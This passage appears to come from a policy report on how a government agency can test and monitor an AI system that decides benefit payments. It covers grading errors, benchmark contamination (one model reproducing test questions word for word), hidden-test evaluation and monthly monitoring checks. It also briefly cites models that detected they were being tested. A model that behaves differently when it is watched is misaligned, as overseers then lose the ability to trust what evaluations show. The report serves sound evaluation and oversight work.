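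Faulty grading can produce results that look normal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran and a cost that was counted twice, and recommends publishing the checks for such faults beside every score. In October 2026, Arena replaced its rules for detecting failed commands because they had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. The change shifted many models' scores. The agency should therefore keep the system's original answers so that it can grade them again if it finds a fault.

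### Systems trained to the metric

A developer can raise a score by training a model on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other test questions that were not in its input. It wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, word for word with their reference solutions.

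When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. It also misses any question that a model has learned but does not reproduce exactly.

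Finished products show similar signs. When the researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 coding tasks and then on altered versions of them, its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. It is more difficult to explain why the model, when asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody, gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

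Comparing two models helps to show whether a system scores lower on new questions because it memorized the old ones or because the new ones are harder. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions. The model scored 1.00 on those and 0.74 on new ones, a gap of 0.26. A model without that training had a gap of 0.10, so *CoEval* attributes the other 0.16 to memorization. The agency could compare the supplier's results on published sample cases and on new ones, and use a rival system's results to check whether the new cases are harder.

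### What independent testing on unseen data adds

An independent tester can take several of these choices away from the supplier. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program in which it runs submitted models on data it has not released. Developers can't train on the test cases, and every model gets the same cases and scoring. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organization that submitted it. A developer can still test many versions on its own data first, but if it submits ten to NIST, all ten results are posted.

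AITE began with three tests. Models classify measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures) in 641 trials, check genetic variants in 10,000, and look for public safety events in video frames in 3,000. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives each score a 95% confidence interval. The public safety test combines its two kinds of error in one figure:

cost = w₁ × rate of missed events + w₂ × rate of false alarms

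where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much each kind of error matters. The agency could use a similar formula to rank suppliers, with a higher weight for wrong payments than for refused claims. It would still need to check each limit separately.

The main scores in all three tests are averages. None of them gives the lowest result for any group or a bound on a rare failure. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results from AITE's tasks on new data and tasks, and state that NIST does not endorse products. The agency would therefore learn little about payment cases in Vietnamese from a good AITE score.

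The agency would get more from AITE by supplying its own test cases. Organizations can offer NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how leading models perform. But the program started with results from a single model, and NIST will accept very few new tests in the first of the program's four phases. For now, the agency has to apply the same method itself, by keeping its test cases secret, running them without the supplier's help and recording every result.

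Test cases are hard to keep secret when the product runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier receives every one. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a solution from Google DeepMind and its partners, in which the model and the test run inside a secure part of a computer that hides each side's material from the other. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. They could not see the model's internal parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. Without such a system, the agency can forbid the supplier to store its test cases or train on them, and can write new cases for each later test.

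### When to test again after purchase

The agency's results apply to one version of the system and to the claimants who were using it at the time. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They conclude that tests before release can't account for everything that happens in real use, and cite cases of models detecting that they were being tested. They list the best timing for monitoring as an open question, so the agency has to write its own triggers for monitoring into the contract.

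The supplier should tell the agency about any change to the model, and the agency should then turn human review back on and repeat the test with new cases. The agency should do the same when its own payment rules change, since the system may still apply the old ones. If the supplier changed the model every month, testing would cost $33,700 a month, so the agency should ask for a version that stays fixed for at least six months.

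Suppose the agency takes over a district with many Arabic speakers, who then make up 5% of its cases. If the system makes wrong payments in 0.17% of all other cases, it could make them in 6% of the Arabic speakers' cases while the overall rate stayed below 0.5%. The system needs a separate test on Arabic speakers' cases before it decides them without review.

To detect an unannounced change, the agency can fully check 500 random cases a month, for $5,000, and repeat the whole test whenever it finds four or more wrong payments. If the true rate of wrong payments were 0.17%, this would cause a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, the check would have a 74% chance of detecting the rise within one month and a 93% chance within two. Complaints can't replace these checks, because people who receive too much money may not notice or report it.

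One serious wrong payment should lead to an investigation even if the monthly count looks normal. The agency looks for the cause, searches earlier cases for the same pattern and tests the system on new cases of that kind. For example, if the system paid a claim twice because the claimant's name had different spellings in two records, staff can find every claimant with two spellings on file. Caseworkers should decide those claims until the supplier has fixed the fault and the agency has tested the fix.
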